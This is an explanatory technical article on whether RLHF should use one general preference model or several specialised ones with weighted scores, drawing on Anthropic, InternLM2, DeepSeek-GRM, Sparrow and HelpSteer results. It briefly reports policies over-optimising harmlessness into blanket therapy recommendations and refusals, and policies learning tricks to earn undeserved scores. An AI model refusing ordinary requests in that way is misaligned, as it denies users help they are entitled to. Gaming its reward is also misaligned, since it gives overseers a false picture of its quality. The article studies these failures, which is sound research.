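# One general preference model or several specialised ones with fitted weights

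## What a preference model is and how its score trains a language model

A preference model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the answer's score. Developers fit it to records of choices in which a person, or an AI system standing in for one, compared two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. The fitted model predicts such choices for answers that nobody has compared. Developers then use its scores to train a language model, making high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and many authors call the preference model a "reward model".

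In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the qualities that a preference model's single score has to compress. These qualities can conflict. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and noted that the best behaviour involves a compromise, since users sometimes ask for help with harmful things. A developer can let a single preference model learn that compromise from the data, or train a separate model for each quality and add the weighted scores together. Which design captures human values better is an open question.

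### From choices to a score

Both designs start from the same kind of record. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes early records at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Each held a prompt, two responses from a language model and a crowdworker's choice between them. Anthropic collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and for harmlessness it asked workers to write prompts that would provoke bad responses. Workers graded their preferences on an eight-point scale, but Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discarded the weakest preferences and counted each of the others equally as a win for the preferred response.

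An AI judge can make the choice instead. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) gave a language model the question, both responses and a written principle, and asked it in multiple-choice form which response was better. They recorded the probability it assigned to each option, for example 0.8 and 0.2, whereas a crowdworker's choice is recorded as a win and a loss. AI judgements are cheap to produce in bulk. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) recommends them for well-defined tasks, and human judgements for matters of value that depend on subtle context.

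To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the scores, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

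Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that maps its internal state at the end of the answer to one number, and adjust the parameters to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the records:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes cost far more than confident successes save.

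These formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A score therefore has no natural zero, and two separately trained models may not share a scale. A gap of 2 means that about 88 judges in 100 would pick the higher-scoring answer, but that answer need not be much better. A trivial flaw that everybody notices can produce a wider gap than a serious flaw that divides the judges.

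A preference model's scores also depend on whose choices it was trained on. Bai, Jones and colleagues trained Anthropic's preference model on crowdworkers' choices and, as one would expect, it agreed more closely with the crowdworkers than with the company's own researchers on about 320 comparisons. The model's predictions can also be wrong. The researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work, one that admitted ignorance and another that was fluent, detailed and subtly wrong. The model gave the wrong answer a much higher score, which may be because it had seen only machine-written answers in training.

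### From a score to a policy

The language model under training is called the policy. In each round it generates answers to a batch of prompts, the preference model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy's parameters slightly towards the answers that scored well. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, adds one more component: a frozen copy of the starting model. This copy supplies the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's answer probabilities away from those of the starting model. The policy's objective is then

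$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $D$ is the collection of prompts. The policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the frozen copy gives it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and the policy's answers. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

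For a fixed score and a positive $\beta$ the best possible policy has an exact form, which Xiao and Zhu derive:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the ideal policy multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. The smaller $\beta$ is, the faster that factor grows, so a modest lead in score can make a response nearly certain. Training only approximates this optimum, and developers sometimes make the penalty very weak. Bai, Jones and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

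Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the score keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure falls. It happens because the preference model is an imperfect proxy for what people want. Xiao and Zhu treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### One score or a weighted sum

A general preference model is a single function $r(x,y)$ that developers fit to every kind of judgement at once. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) used one in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They treated its output as a harmlessness score but had also trained it to predict helpfulness, because a language model can be harmless by refusing to help with anything.

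In the other design, developers train $K$ specialised preference models, each for one quality, rule or domain, and combine them:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, r_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_k$ is the score from the $k$-th model and $w_k$ is its weight. The policy's objective is the same as before, with $R$ in place of $r$. The ratios between the weights determine which answer gets the highest combined score. Their overall size matters only relative to the KL penalty, so doubling every weight has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving $\beta$.

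Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained both specialised and general preference models from the same pre-trained language model. They trained one specialised model on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harmlessness. They trained a third model on both sets together, which makes it general, at least across these two qualities.

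A general model could in principle reproduce any weighted sum exactly, because $R$ is a function of the prompt and the answer. The designs therefore differ in what they learn from a limited number of noisy records, and in what the developer can inspect and change afterwards.

The distinction between general and specialised preference models is also less sharp than the formulas suggest. Kundu and colleagues wrote separate principles for five undesirable traits, including a stated desire for power and a stated desire for self-preservation, then pooled the resulting records and trained one model on all five. That model is specialised compared with a model of everything people care about, but general with respect to the five traits. Any helpfulness model is similar, because it has to combine accuracy, length and tone into one score.

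### Two answers and a weight

Suppose two specialised models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, score two answers to the same prompt. Answer A gets 2.0 for helpfulness and −1.0 for harmlessness. Answer B gets 0.5 and 1.0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, about 82% of judges would call A more helpful, and about 88% would call B more harmless.

Such conflicts are easy to find. *Safe RLHF* (2023) presents a training method for which annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the paper's example of two responses to the question of how to become a serial killer, the more complete and better organised response ranks higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness.

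Now let the weight on helpfulness be $w$ and the weight on harmlessness $1-w$. The combined scores are

$$R(A) = 2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1, \qquad R(B) = 0.5w + (1-w) = 1 - 0.5w$$

They are equal when $3.5w = 2$, so $w = 4/7$, or about 0.57. Below that weight B wins, and above it A wins. The last column of the table shows what the ideal policy would do with the result if the starting model gave both answers equally often and $\beta$ were 0.1 (a value picked for illustration).

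| Weight on helpfulness | Score of A | Score of B | Odds in the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 12 to 1 for B |
| 4/7 | 0.71 | 0.71 | even |
| 0.7 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 90 to 1 for A |

Changing the weight by 0.2 takes the policy from nearly always giving B rather than A to nearly always doing the reverse. Even if both scores are perfectly accurate, choosing the weight requires a value judgment about how much harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth. The weight also has to correct for any difference in scale between the models, which is a technical matter. Developers can fit the weight to people's overall choices, but then those people make the value judgment, and the developers decide whom to ask.

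A general model contains the same decision. If 60 of 100 judges pick B as the better answer overall, a general model that fits this result scores B higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. The weighted sum gives the same gap when $w$ is about 0.46, so on this pair the general model behaves as if helpfulness had that weight, although nobody chose the number and it appears nowhere in the model. The implied weight may well differ on another pair. That could be a strength if people weigh the qualities differently for a medical question and for a joke, but it could equally be an accident of the data.

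A preference model is more likely to settle a trade-off by accident when no judge ever faced it. The main dataset of Bai, Jones and colleagues held about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and each comparison covered only one of the two qualities. A model trained on the mixture still ranks a helpful but harmful answer against an unhelpful but harmless one, and that ranking must come from the proportions of the mixture and from how the network happens to generalise. With an AI judge, people can have even less say in the trade-off. Kundu and colleagues trained one preference model on choices that an AI judge made with little more instruction than to do what is best for humanity, and they describe leaving the AI to interpret that phrase as a potentially huge problem.

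### Why an ensemble is a different thing

The formula for $R$ also describes an ensemble, a group of preference models that developers train for the same purpose and combine to reduce error. Xiao and Zhu present both cases under one equation, although the weights mean different things in each. Developers can train the component models on different subsets of a dataset, or have each model assess a different aspect, such as factual accuracy or completeness.

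If answer A's scores of 2.0 and −1.0 came from an ensemble of two helpfulness models on a common scale, at least one model would have to be badly wrong. The average of 0.5 would be a reasonable guess at the true value, but the wide disagreement would be a reason to distrust it. If the errors of $K$ such models were independent, the variance of the average's error would be $1/K$ of a single model's. When one score is for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, both can be right. The difference between them then reflects the answer itself, and averaging them sets an exchange rate between the two qualities rather than improving the estimate of either. The weights in an ensemble, by contrast, can be judged by which members predict best. A developer can combine the two approaches by using a small ensemble for each $r_k$.

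### Two ways to be better

Researchers compare the designs in two ways. To test which predicts human judgements better, they set aside some comparisons during training and count how often the higher score goes to the answer that people chose. To test which gives a better policy after training, they have to train language models against each kind of score and let people compare the models' answers.

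A preference model that accurately predicts which answers people prefer may still train a language model poorly. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, but the language model's training objective also depends on the size of the difference. Multiplying every score by five leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the scores' pull on the language model five times as strong relative to the KL penalty. Researchers also measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, while a language model in training keeps producing new ones. These are increasingly the kind that the preference model scores highest, whether or not people would agree.

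Most comparisons address only one of the two questions. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 preference models but no policy, so their results cover only how well the models predict preferences. Kundu and colleagues tested their preference models on multiple-choice questions, then trained policies using the "good for humanity" model and had crowdworkers compare the policies' answers with those of other assistants.

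## One general model trained on every kind of judgement

To train a single general preference model, a developer has to pool comparisons that people made by different criteria. One worker picked the more useful answer, another the less harmful one, and a third the better summary of an article. The developer reduces these records to a common format and trains one network on all of them.

### What goes into the pool

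Anthropic's early assistant illustrates the steps, though it dates from 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and saw two replies at every turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply on the helpfulness task and the *more harmful* one on the harmlessness task.

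Anthropic left workers to interpret both qualities for themselves. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. "Helpful" in these data therefore means something like useful, well written and apparently honest. Workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, so the data also combine judgements from people who disagree, which is a separate problem.

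Before training, the developer has to reverse the choices from the harmlessness task, so that the less harmful reply counts as the winner. The records then no longer show which question the worker was answering, so the network has to infer it from the conversation. Bai, Jones and colleagues suspect that their models in effect classified the conversation first and then scored the reply by the standard that fits.

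If that is right, the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on how the network separates two sorts of prompt. A request for help with a bank robbery clearly belongs to one sort. A question about how much of a painkiller is dangerous could belong to either, and the pool may hold no record that shows which standard applies.

### Shares of the data as hidden weights

Training minimises the average loss over all the records. If the pool holds $n_d$ comparisons of kind $d$, and $N$ in total, that average is

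$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_d \frac{n_d}{N}\, \mathcal{L}_d$$

where $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the average loss on kind $d$. Each kind's share of the data multiplies its loss, just as an explicit weight would. In Anthropic's main dataset helpfulness made up 69% of the comparisons, and that was its weight. A later round added 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness, and took the weight to 73%. The purpose of that round was to collect judgements on better answers, and the change of weight came along with it.

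In the earlier example, 82% of judges would call answer A more helpful and 88% would call answer B more harmless. If the network cannot tell from the prompt which question the judges were answering, it fits the pooled percentage. When 69% of the records are helpfulness judgements, A wins 60% of the comparisons and scores about 0.4 points higher than B. With an even split, A wins only 47%, and B scores about 0.13 points higher.

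Pooling counts votes, so harmlessness can never contribute more than its share of the mix. In a weighted sum, by contrast, a wide enough gap in harmlessness can outweigh any lead in helpfulness. With Anthropic's mix, A would win the pool if more than 73% of the helpfulness judges picked it, even if every harmlessness judge rejected it.

The mix of judgements in the training data matters much less when the network can distinguish the different kinds and is large enough to fit each of them, because it can then reach a low loss on all of them at once. The mix matters most when prompts are ambiguous or the network is small.

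Counting records can also give the wrong figure for each domain's share of the training. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained judges that write a critique before their verdict, and the critiques differ in length between mathematics, code and safety. Training that averages the loss over tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces) therefore gives the domains unequal weight even when they have equal numbers of prompts. To correct this, they set a target share for each domain and rescaled its loss to match.

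Developers can also let an algorithm set each dataset's share of the training mixture. Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, did this with HelpSteer, a dataset of answers rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They built three training sets from the same prompts and answers, one labelled with the coherence ratings, one with the verbosity ratings and one with random numbers. They used bilevel learning, in which the lower level fits a preference model to the weighted mixture of the three sets and the upper level adjusts the weights so that the fitted model predicts held-out ratings well on all five criteria.

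Because the three sets hold identical answers, the meaning of the weights is unusually clear. The model predicts ratings rather than choices, and training minimises the squared error. For one answer with labels $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to one, the prediction with the lowest loss is

$$r = \arg\min_r \sum_{n=1}^{3} w_n (r - s_n)^2 = \sum_{n=1}^{3} w_n s_n$$

If an answer gets 4 for coherence and 1 for verbosity, and the weights are 0.7 for coherence, 0.3 for verbosity and zero for the random set, the general model should learn to output 3.1. In this setting, a general model with data shares is a weighted sum, with the adding done during training.

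No single mixture is best for all five criteria, so the upper level needs priorities. Zhang and colleagues gave one criterion a priority of 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each, then did the same with a different criterion favoured. When they plotted the results across the criteria, their solutions covered an area at least 36% larger than those of three earlier algorithms. However, their preference model was a small network, and they did not use it to train a policy. Tuning the shares of the mixture makes the trade-off visible again, but the priorities are also weights that a person has to choose, and a general model was supposed to make that kind of decision unnecessary.

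### How the mixture affected accuracy and the policy

Bai, Jones and colleagues measured how the shares of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in the training data affect a preference model. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind did far worse on the other than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. This means that the two standards favour opposite answers, as they would if the fuller answer to a harmful request is usually also the more harmful one.

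Training on mixtures of both kinds of data fixed this, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. Larger models were also less sensitive when the data stayed fixed and the harmlessness loss was multiplied by a factor. Raising the factor from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and only 1.5% for the largest. The average of the helpfulness and harmlessness accuracies was highest at a factor of 2 or 3. This is roughly as expected, since the data held about twice as many comparisons for helpfulness as for harmlessness and the average counts both equally.

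Mixing did make calibration slightly worse. Preference models trained only on helpfulness gave probabilities that matched the workers' choices very closely, but those trained on the mixture were slightly under-confident. The gaps between their scores were a little too narrow, which also weakens the score's influence on the policy.

The conflict was more serious once policy training began. Early on, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. To find out why, Bai, Jones and colleagues split the scores by prompt type. The policy's answers to harmlessness prompts already scored near the top of the range in the training data, while its answers to helpfulness prompts scored well within that range. The policy had over-optimised harmlessness and still had room to improve on helpfulness.

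They blamed how they had collected the data. Workers had always continued the conversation with the more harmful reply, so beyond the first turn the data showed what to avoid but never what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like. Such an answer might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it. A flat refusal is easy to learn and earns a very good score on a harmful request.

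Their partial fix was to train the policy on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts. The mix of prompts in policy training is another hidden weight, separate from the mix of comparisons used to train the preference model. The finished policies were both very helpful and much less harmful than policies trained for helpfulness alone, so one score could be used to train both qualities, but only after the prompt mix was adjusted separately.

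### A different instruction for each domain

A developer can keep one model and still specify which standard it should apply. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe such a model in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, for InternLM2, a family of open language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners. They pooled 2.4 million preference pairs from dialogue, article writing, poetry, summarisation, coding, mathematics and formatted output, and began each record with a system prompt, a fixed instruction for its domain. During policy training, they add the instruction for the query's domain to the preference model's input before it scores the answer, but not to the policy's input.

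The instruction restores the label that ordinary pooling discards. To measure how much this helps, Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter preference model on the same mixture with and without the instructions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version got right.

| Test data | Without instructions | With instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness (base) | 73.3 | 75.1 | 1.8 |
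| Anthropic, helpfulness (online) | 64.5 | 67.0 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 72.5 | 73.2 | 0.7 |
| Summaries | 68.3 | 75.4 | 7.1 |
| Reddit replies | 69.2 | 75.8 | 6.5 |
| Mathematics | 72.1 | 77.2 | 5.1 |

The instructions helped everywhere, by about 4 points on average. Harmlessness gained least, which is a little odd, because one would expect the largest gain there if the instructions worked mainly by separating conflicting standards. UltraRM, another group's preference model that they also tested, got 75% on the first helpfulness set and only 37% on harmlessness, the same below-chance pattern that Anthropic had seen.

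These results support giving a pooled model a label for each query's domain. They don't show that the labelled model matches a set of specialised ones, because the test included no specialised models trained on the same data. Someone also has to assign each query to a domain, and a medical question in a role-play could belong to several.

Cai and colleagues also changed the loss so that easy comparisons count for less. A comparison the model already gets right with 60% confidence keeps 64% of its usual loss, and one at 90% keeps 4%. This prevents the many easy records from dominating, but a domain full of easy comparisons also loses weight as training goes on, whatever its share of the pool.

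They used the model to train policies with RLHF. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers with those of a baseline model, the 20-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose from 8.0% before RLHF to 21.8% after it. On IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether answers follow instructions about things like letter case and keywords, the same policy's score fell from 48.7 to 42.2, even though the pool had included formatted output. These results compare RLHF with no RLHF, so they don't show how specialised models would have done.

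### Judges that write before they score

The other way to tell one model what to judge is to let it write the standard itself. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge. The model reads the prompt and one or more answers, writes principles suited to the case, critiques the answers against those principles, and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

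In the first stage of training, the developers sample judgements from existing models, discard the wrong ones and those on questions that the models always get right, and fine-tune the judge on the rest. In the second stage, the judge earns +1 when it gives the highest score to the answer labelled best in the data, and −1 otherwise. This reward depends only on the scores, so training favours principles that lead to correct scores without grading the principles directly.

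In a preliminary test, GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of hard chat comparisons barely changed when it wrote its own principles, at 75.9% with them and 76.1% without. When Liu and colleagues kept only principles that had led to a correct verdict, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.8%, and the smaller Gemma-2-27B's rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. Selecting these principles required knowing the right answers, so the gains show how much good principles could help, not what a judge can achieve alone. The trained judge does write useful principles, since removing the principle-writing step lowered its average over four benchmarks from 69.9 to 67.5.

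The judge samples its text, so it can score the same answers many times with different principles. The developers add up the scores, and they can first use a second preference model to discard the weaker half of the critiques. The next table compares this judge with an ordinary Bradley-Terry preference model that they trained from the same base model on all the compatible data.

| Benchmark | Bradley-Terry model | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements, filtered |
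|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE, preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

With a single judgement, the written critique improves the average score only slightly. It raises the score a lot on RMB but lowers it a lot on answers whose correctness can be verified. Liu and colleagues conclude that their judge is less biased towards particular domains than models that output only a number. But the gap between its best and worst benchmark scores is no narrower (26 points against 24), so the claim can only hold if bias is measured relative to other judges' scores on each benchmark. They left using the judge in policy training to future work.

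### How evenly general judges score

An average can hide a weak domain, and weak domains are easier to see on some benchmarks than on others. The domains in the original RewardBench are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter preference model that averages 93.6% on RewardBench, with scores from 89.7% on hard chat to 96.9% on reasoning. GPT-4o's scores range from 76.1% on hard chat to 96.1% on its best domain. Hard chat was the weakest domain for every judge in the comparison.

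A good score on RewardBench doesn't guarantee good scores on other benchmarks. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest RewardBench score, 94.1%, but the lowest overall average, because it scored only 56.6% on each of the two parts of PPE. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as nearly saturated and says it favours models trained on preferences generated by GPT-4. The paper also reports that GPT-4o and leading preference models score only about 64% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise factual and logical correctness in hard problems.

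RewardBench 2 is a harder successor. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as 1,865 cases in six subsets: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. In every subset except ties, a judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. Most models in the older comparisons date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to how evenly the strongest 2026 judges would score across these subsets.

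### Why developers choose one model

Shared learning is the main attraction. Su and colleagues set out when to expect it. If $g_d$ is the gradient of the loss on domain $d$ (the direction in the network's parameters that raises that loss fastest), $\lambda_d$ the domain's weight and $\eta$ the step size, one step of pooled training changes the loss on domain $e$ by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_e \approx -\eta \Big[ \lambda_e \lVert g_e \rVert^2 + \sum_{d \neq e} \lambda_d \langle g_e, g_d \rangle \Big]$$

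The first term is the progress from the domain's own data. The inner product $\langle g_e, g_d \rangle$ is positive when two domains move the parameters in similar directions, so that training on one helps the other, and negative when they move them in opposite directions, so that training on one undoes progress on the other.

Adding domains one after another to the training of a 7-billion-parameter judge improved its accuracy in some other domains and reduced it in others. Data on mathematics raised its accuracy on code from 86.8% to 91.6% before it had seen any of the code data, but lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. Bai, Jones and colleagues had earlier found that large preference models trained on summaries together with helpfulness and harmlessness did as well on each as models trained on that one alone. They concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness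 was fairly unusual.

One model also takes less compute and memory to run than several. The usual training set-up for InternLM2 already holds four networks of equal size in memory: the policy, its frozen copy, the preference model and a network that estimates future scores. Each specialised preference model of the same size would add another. But this saving applies to models that output a score directly. A judge that writes 32 critiques for every answer may well use more compute than several specialised models that each produce a number.

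With a general model, developers also don't have to put separately trained scores on a common scale, and the model can learn a rule that a fixed weighted sum cannot express. In many cases, as Bai, Jones and colleagues put it, harmlessness acts as a constraint on helpfulness. A fixed weight on completeness gives credit to a complete recipe for a nerve agent just as it does to a complete recipe for bread, so the harmlessness penalty has to be large enough to cancel that credit. Someone who judges the whole answer can simply prefer the refusal. A general model can learn this preference, but only if the comparisons it is trained on cover such cases, and a weighted sum can imitate it if the weights change with the prompt.

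### Interference and hidden errors

Su and colleagues reversed the safety losses above when they finally added safety data, which raised accuracy on safety to 82.2%. Interference lowered accuracy on mathematics from a peak of 96.4% to 92.6%, but the finished judge still beat its starting point by at least 6 points in all three domains.

Their remedy trains a specialist judge for each domain and then merges the specialists into one model. The merged model writes critiques, and the matching specialist rates which tokens in each critique are more or less likely. This raised the average over several benchmarks by 4.6% to 5.5% relative to pooled training, and in some domains the merged model did better than its teacher. Some of the gain may come from richer feedback rather than from removing interference, because the specialists gave feedback on every token, while the pooled judge got feedback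 only on whether its final verdict was right.

Developers can still measure the hidden trade-off. They can hold back comparisons of each kind from training, or write pairs of answers in which one quality conflicts with another, and see which answer scores higher. Anthropic found its over-optimised policies by splitting the score in this way, which it could do because it knew which prompts came from the harmlessness task. If a pool of comparisons has no such labels, developers have to create them first, and a test can reveal only the conflicts that somebody thought to include.

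Errors are harder to trace with a single general model. When Anthropic's preference model favoured the fluent but wrong account of US elections, its score didn't show whether the model had failed to detect the error or had detected it but given fluency more weight. A separate accuracy score would have helped distinguish these two cases. Written critiques help somewhat, but a judge's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its verdict.

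Developers can also repair a general model without diagnosing the cause of its errors. During the training of InternLM2, Cai and colleagues looked for tricks the policy had learned for earning undeserved scores. For each trick, they wrote 20 to 100 preference pairs that favour the honest answer, and adding these to the training data largely stopped the trick. But all domains share the same parameters, so a patch for one can shift scores in another, and the developer has to retest every domain.

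## How specialised models divide the judgement

Before training specialised preference models, a developer has to decide how to divide up the qualities of a good answer. The coarsest division is by broad quality, as in Meta's Llama 2, which had one preference model for helpfulness and another for safety. Finer divisions give a separate score to each written rule, each rated attribute, each question on a list for an AI judge, or each fact that a program can check. Some researchers also have annotators judge separate spans of text within an answer. Some of these scores don't come from models trained on people's choices, but any of them can serve as $r_k$ in the weighted sum.

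### Written rules

DeepMind's Sparrow is a chatbot that answers factual questions with the help of web searches. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues broke its goals of being helpful, correct and harmless into 23 short rules, including one against threats and another against needless repetition.

Crowdworkers did two separate tasks for Sparrow. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible replies. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained Bradley-Terry preference models on the choices and a rule model on the verdicts. The rule model reads a conversation and the text of one rule, then estimates the probability that the chatbot followed it. The same network handles all 23 rules, so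 each rule is judged separately without needing its own model.

During training, a reply $s$ in a conversation $c$ earned

$$R(s \mid c) = \tilde R_{\text{pref}}(s \mid c) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde R_{\text{rule}_i}(s \mid c) - aT - b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{badly formatted}]$$

The tildes mark scores rescaled by their running mean and standard deviation, $n$ is the number of rules, and $T$ is the reply's length in tokens. The constant $a$ is small and $b$ is large, so bad formatting lowers the score much more than length does.

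Apart from the effects of rescaling, every rule has the same weight, so a threat is penalised no more than a repetition. Each rule also has only 1/23 of the preference score's weight. When Sparrow picked the best of eight finished replies, Glaese and colleagues instead used the geometric mean of the rule probabilities, which penalises a single clear violation more. If a reply has a 1% chance of following one rule and certainly follows the other 22, the ordinary average is 0.96 and the geometric mean is 0.82.

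Crowdworkers trying to make the finished chatbot break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, and raters preferred its answers to those of the language model it started from. Training on the preference score alone also produced answers that people liked much better, but those answers broke the rules more often. The rule scores therefore added information that the preference score lacked, at least for a 2022 language model.

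### Rated attributes

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets divide helpfulness into attributes. For the original dataset, described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 annotators rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness and four attributes. Each answer was rated on its own rather than compared with another. Correctness means that the answer has all the relevant facts and no errors, and coherence means that it is clear and consistent. Complexity is how much expertise it would take to write the answer, and verbosity is how much detail it includes.

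In *HelpSteer2*, the successor to *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer and kept 21,362 rated answers. They trained a preference model with five outputs, one for each quality rated. For a thorough but partly wrong answer, it might give 2.1 for helpfulness, 2.0 for correctness, 3.7 for coherence, 1.8 for complexity and 2.9 for verbosity.

The table shows how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness in the two datasets. Its last column gives the annotators' agreement in HelpSteer2 after filtering, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on helpfulness itself was 0.79.

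| Attribute | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In the original HelpSteer, the four attributes together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, but correctness alone accounts for 72.7%, so the other three add almost nothing. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89%. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to stronger language models, whose answers are nearly all coherent (their average coherence rating is 3.64 out of 4) and so differ mainly in factual errors. Annotators also rated all five qualities of the same answer, so a good overall impression may have raised several ratings at once.

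Ratings of single answers and choices between two answers normally come from different datasets, which makes the two methods hard to compare. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) solved this by having annotators also compare the two HelpSteer2 answers to each prompt and mark the preferred one as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers then used each kind of data to train preference models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on RewardBench.

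| Training data and method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Choices, standard Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then choices with strength | 93.7 |

Helpfulness ratings and pairwise preferences did about equally well once the Bradley-Terry loss took the strength of preference into account. They also complement each other, because the preferences include information missing from the ratings. When annotators gave both answers the same helpfulness rating, they still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

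Predicting all five ratings was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than predicting helpfulness alone. With 2,985 comparisons, that gap could easily be chance, and the five-output model did better on hard chat (85.5% against 84.2%). Still, these results don't suggest that the extra attributes made the model more accurate. Their main advantage is that people can interpret them. A rating of 4 means "perfectly helpful" on any prompt, whereas the best Bradley-Terry model's scores have no natural zero and ranged from about −33 to 3.

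### Questions for an AI judge

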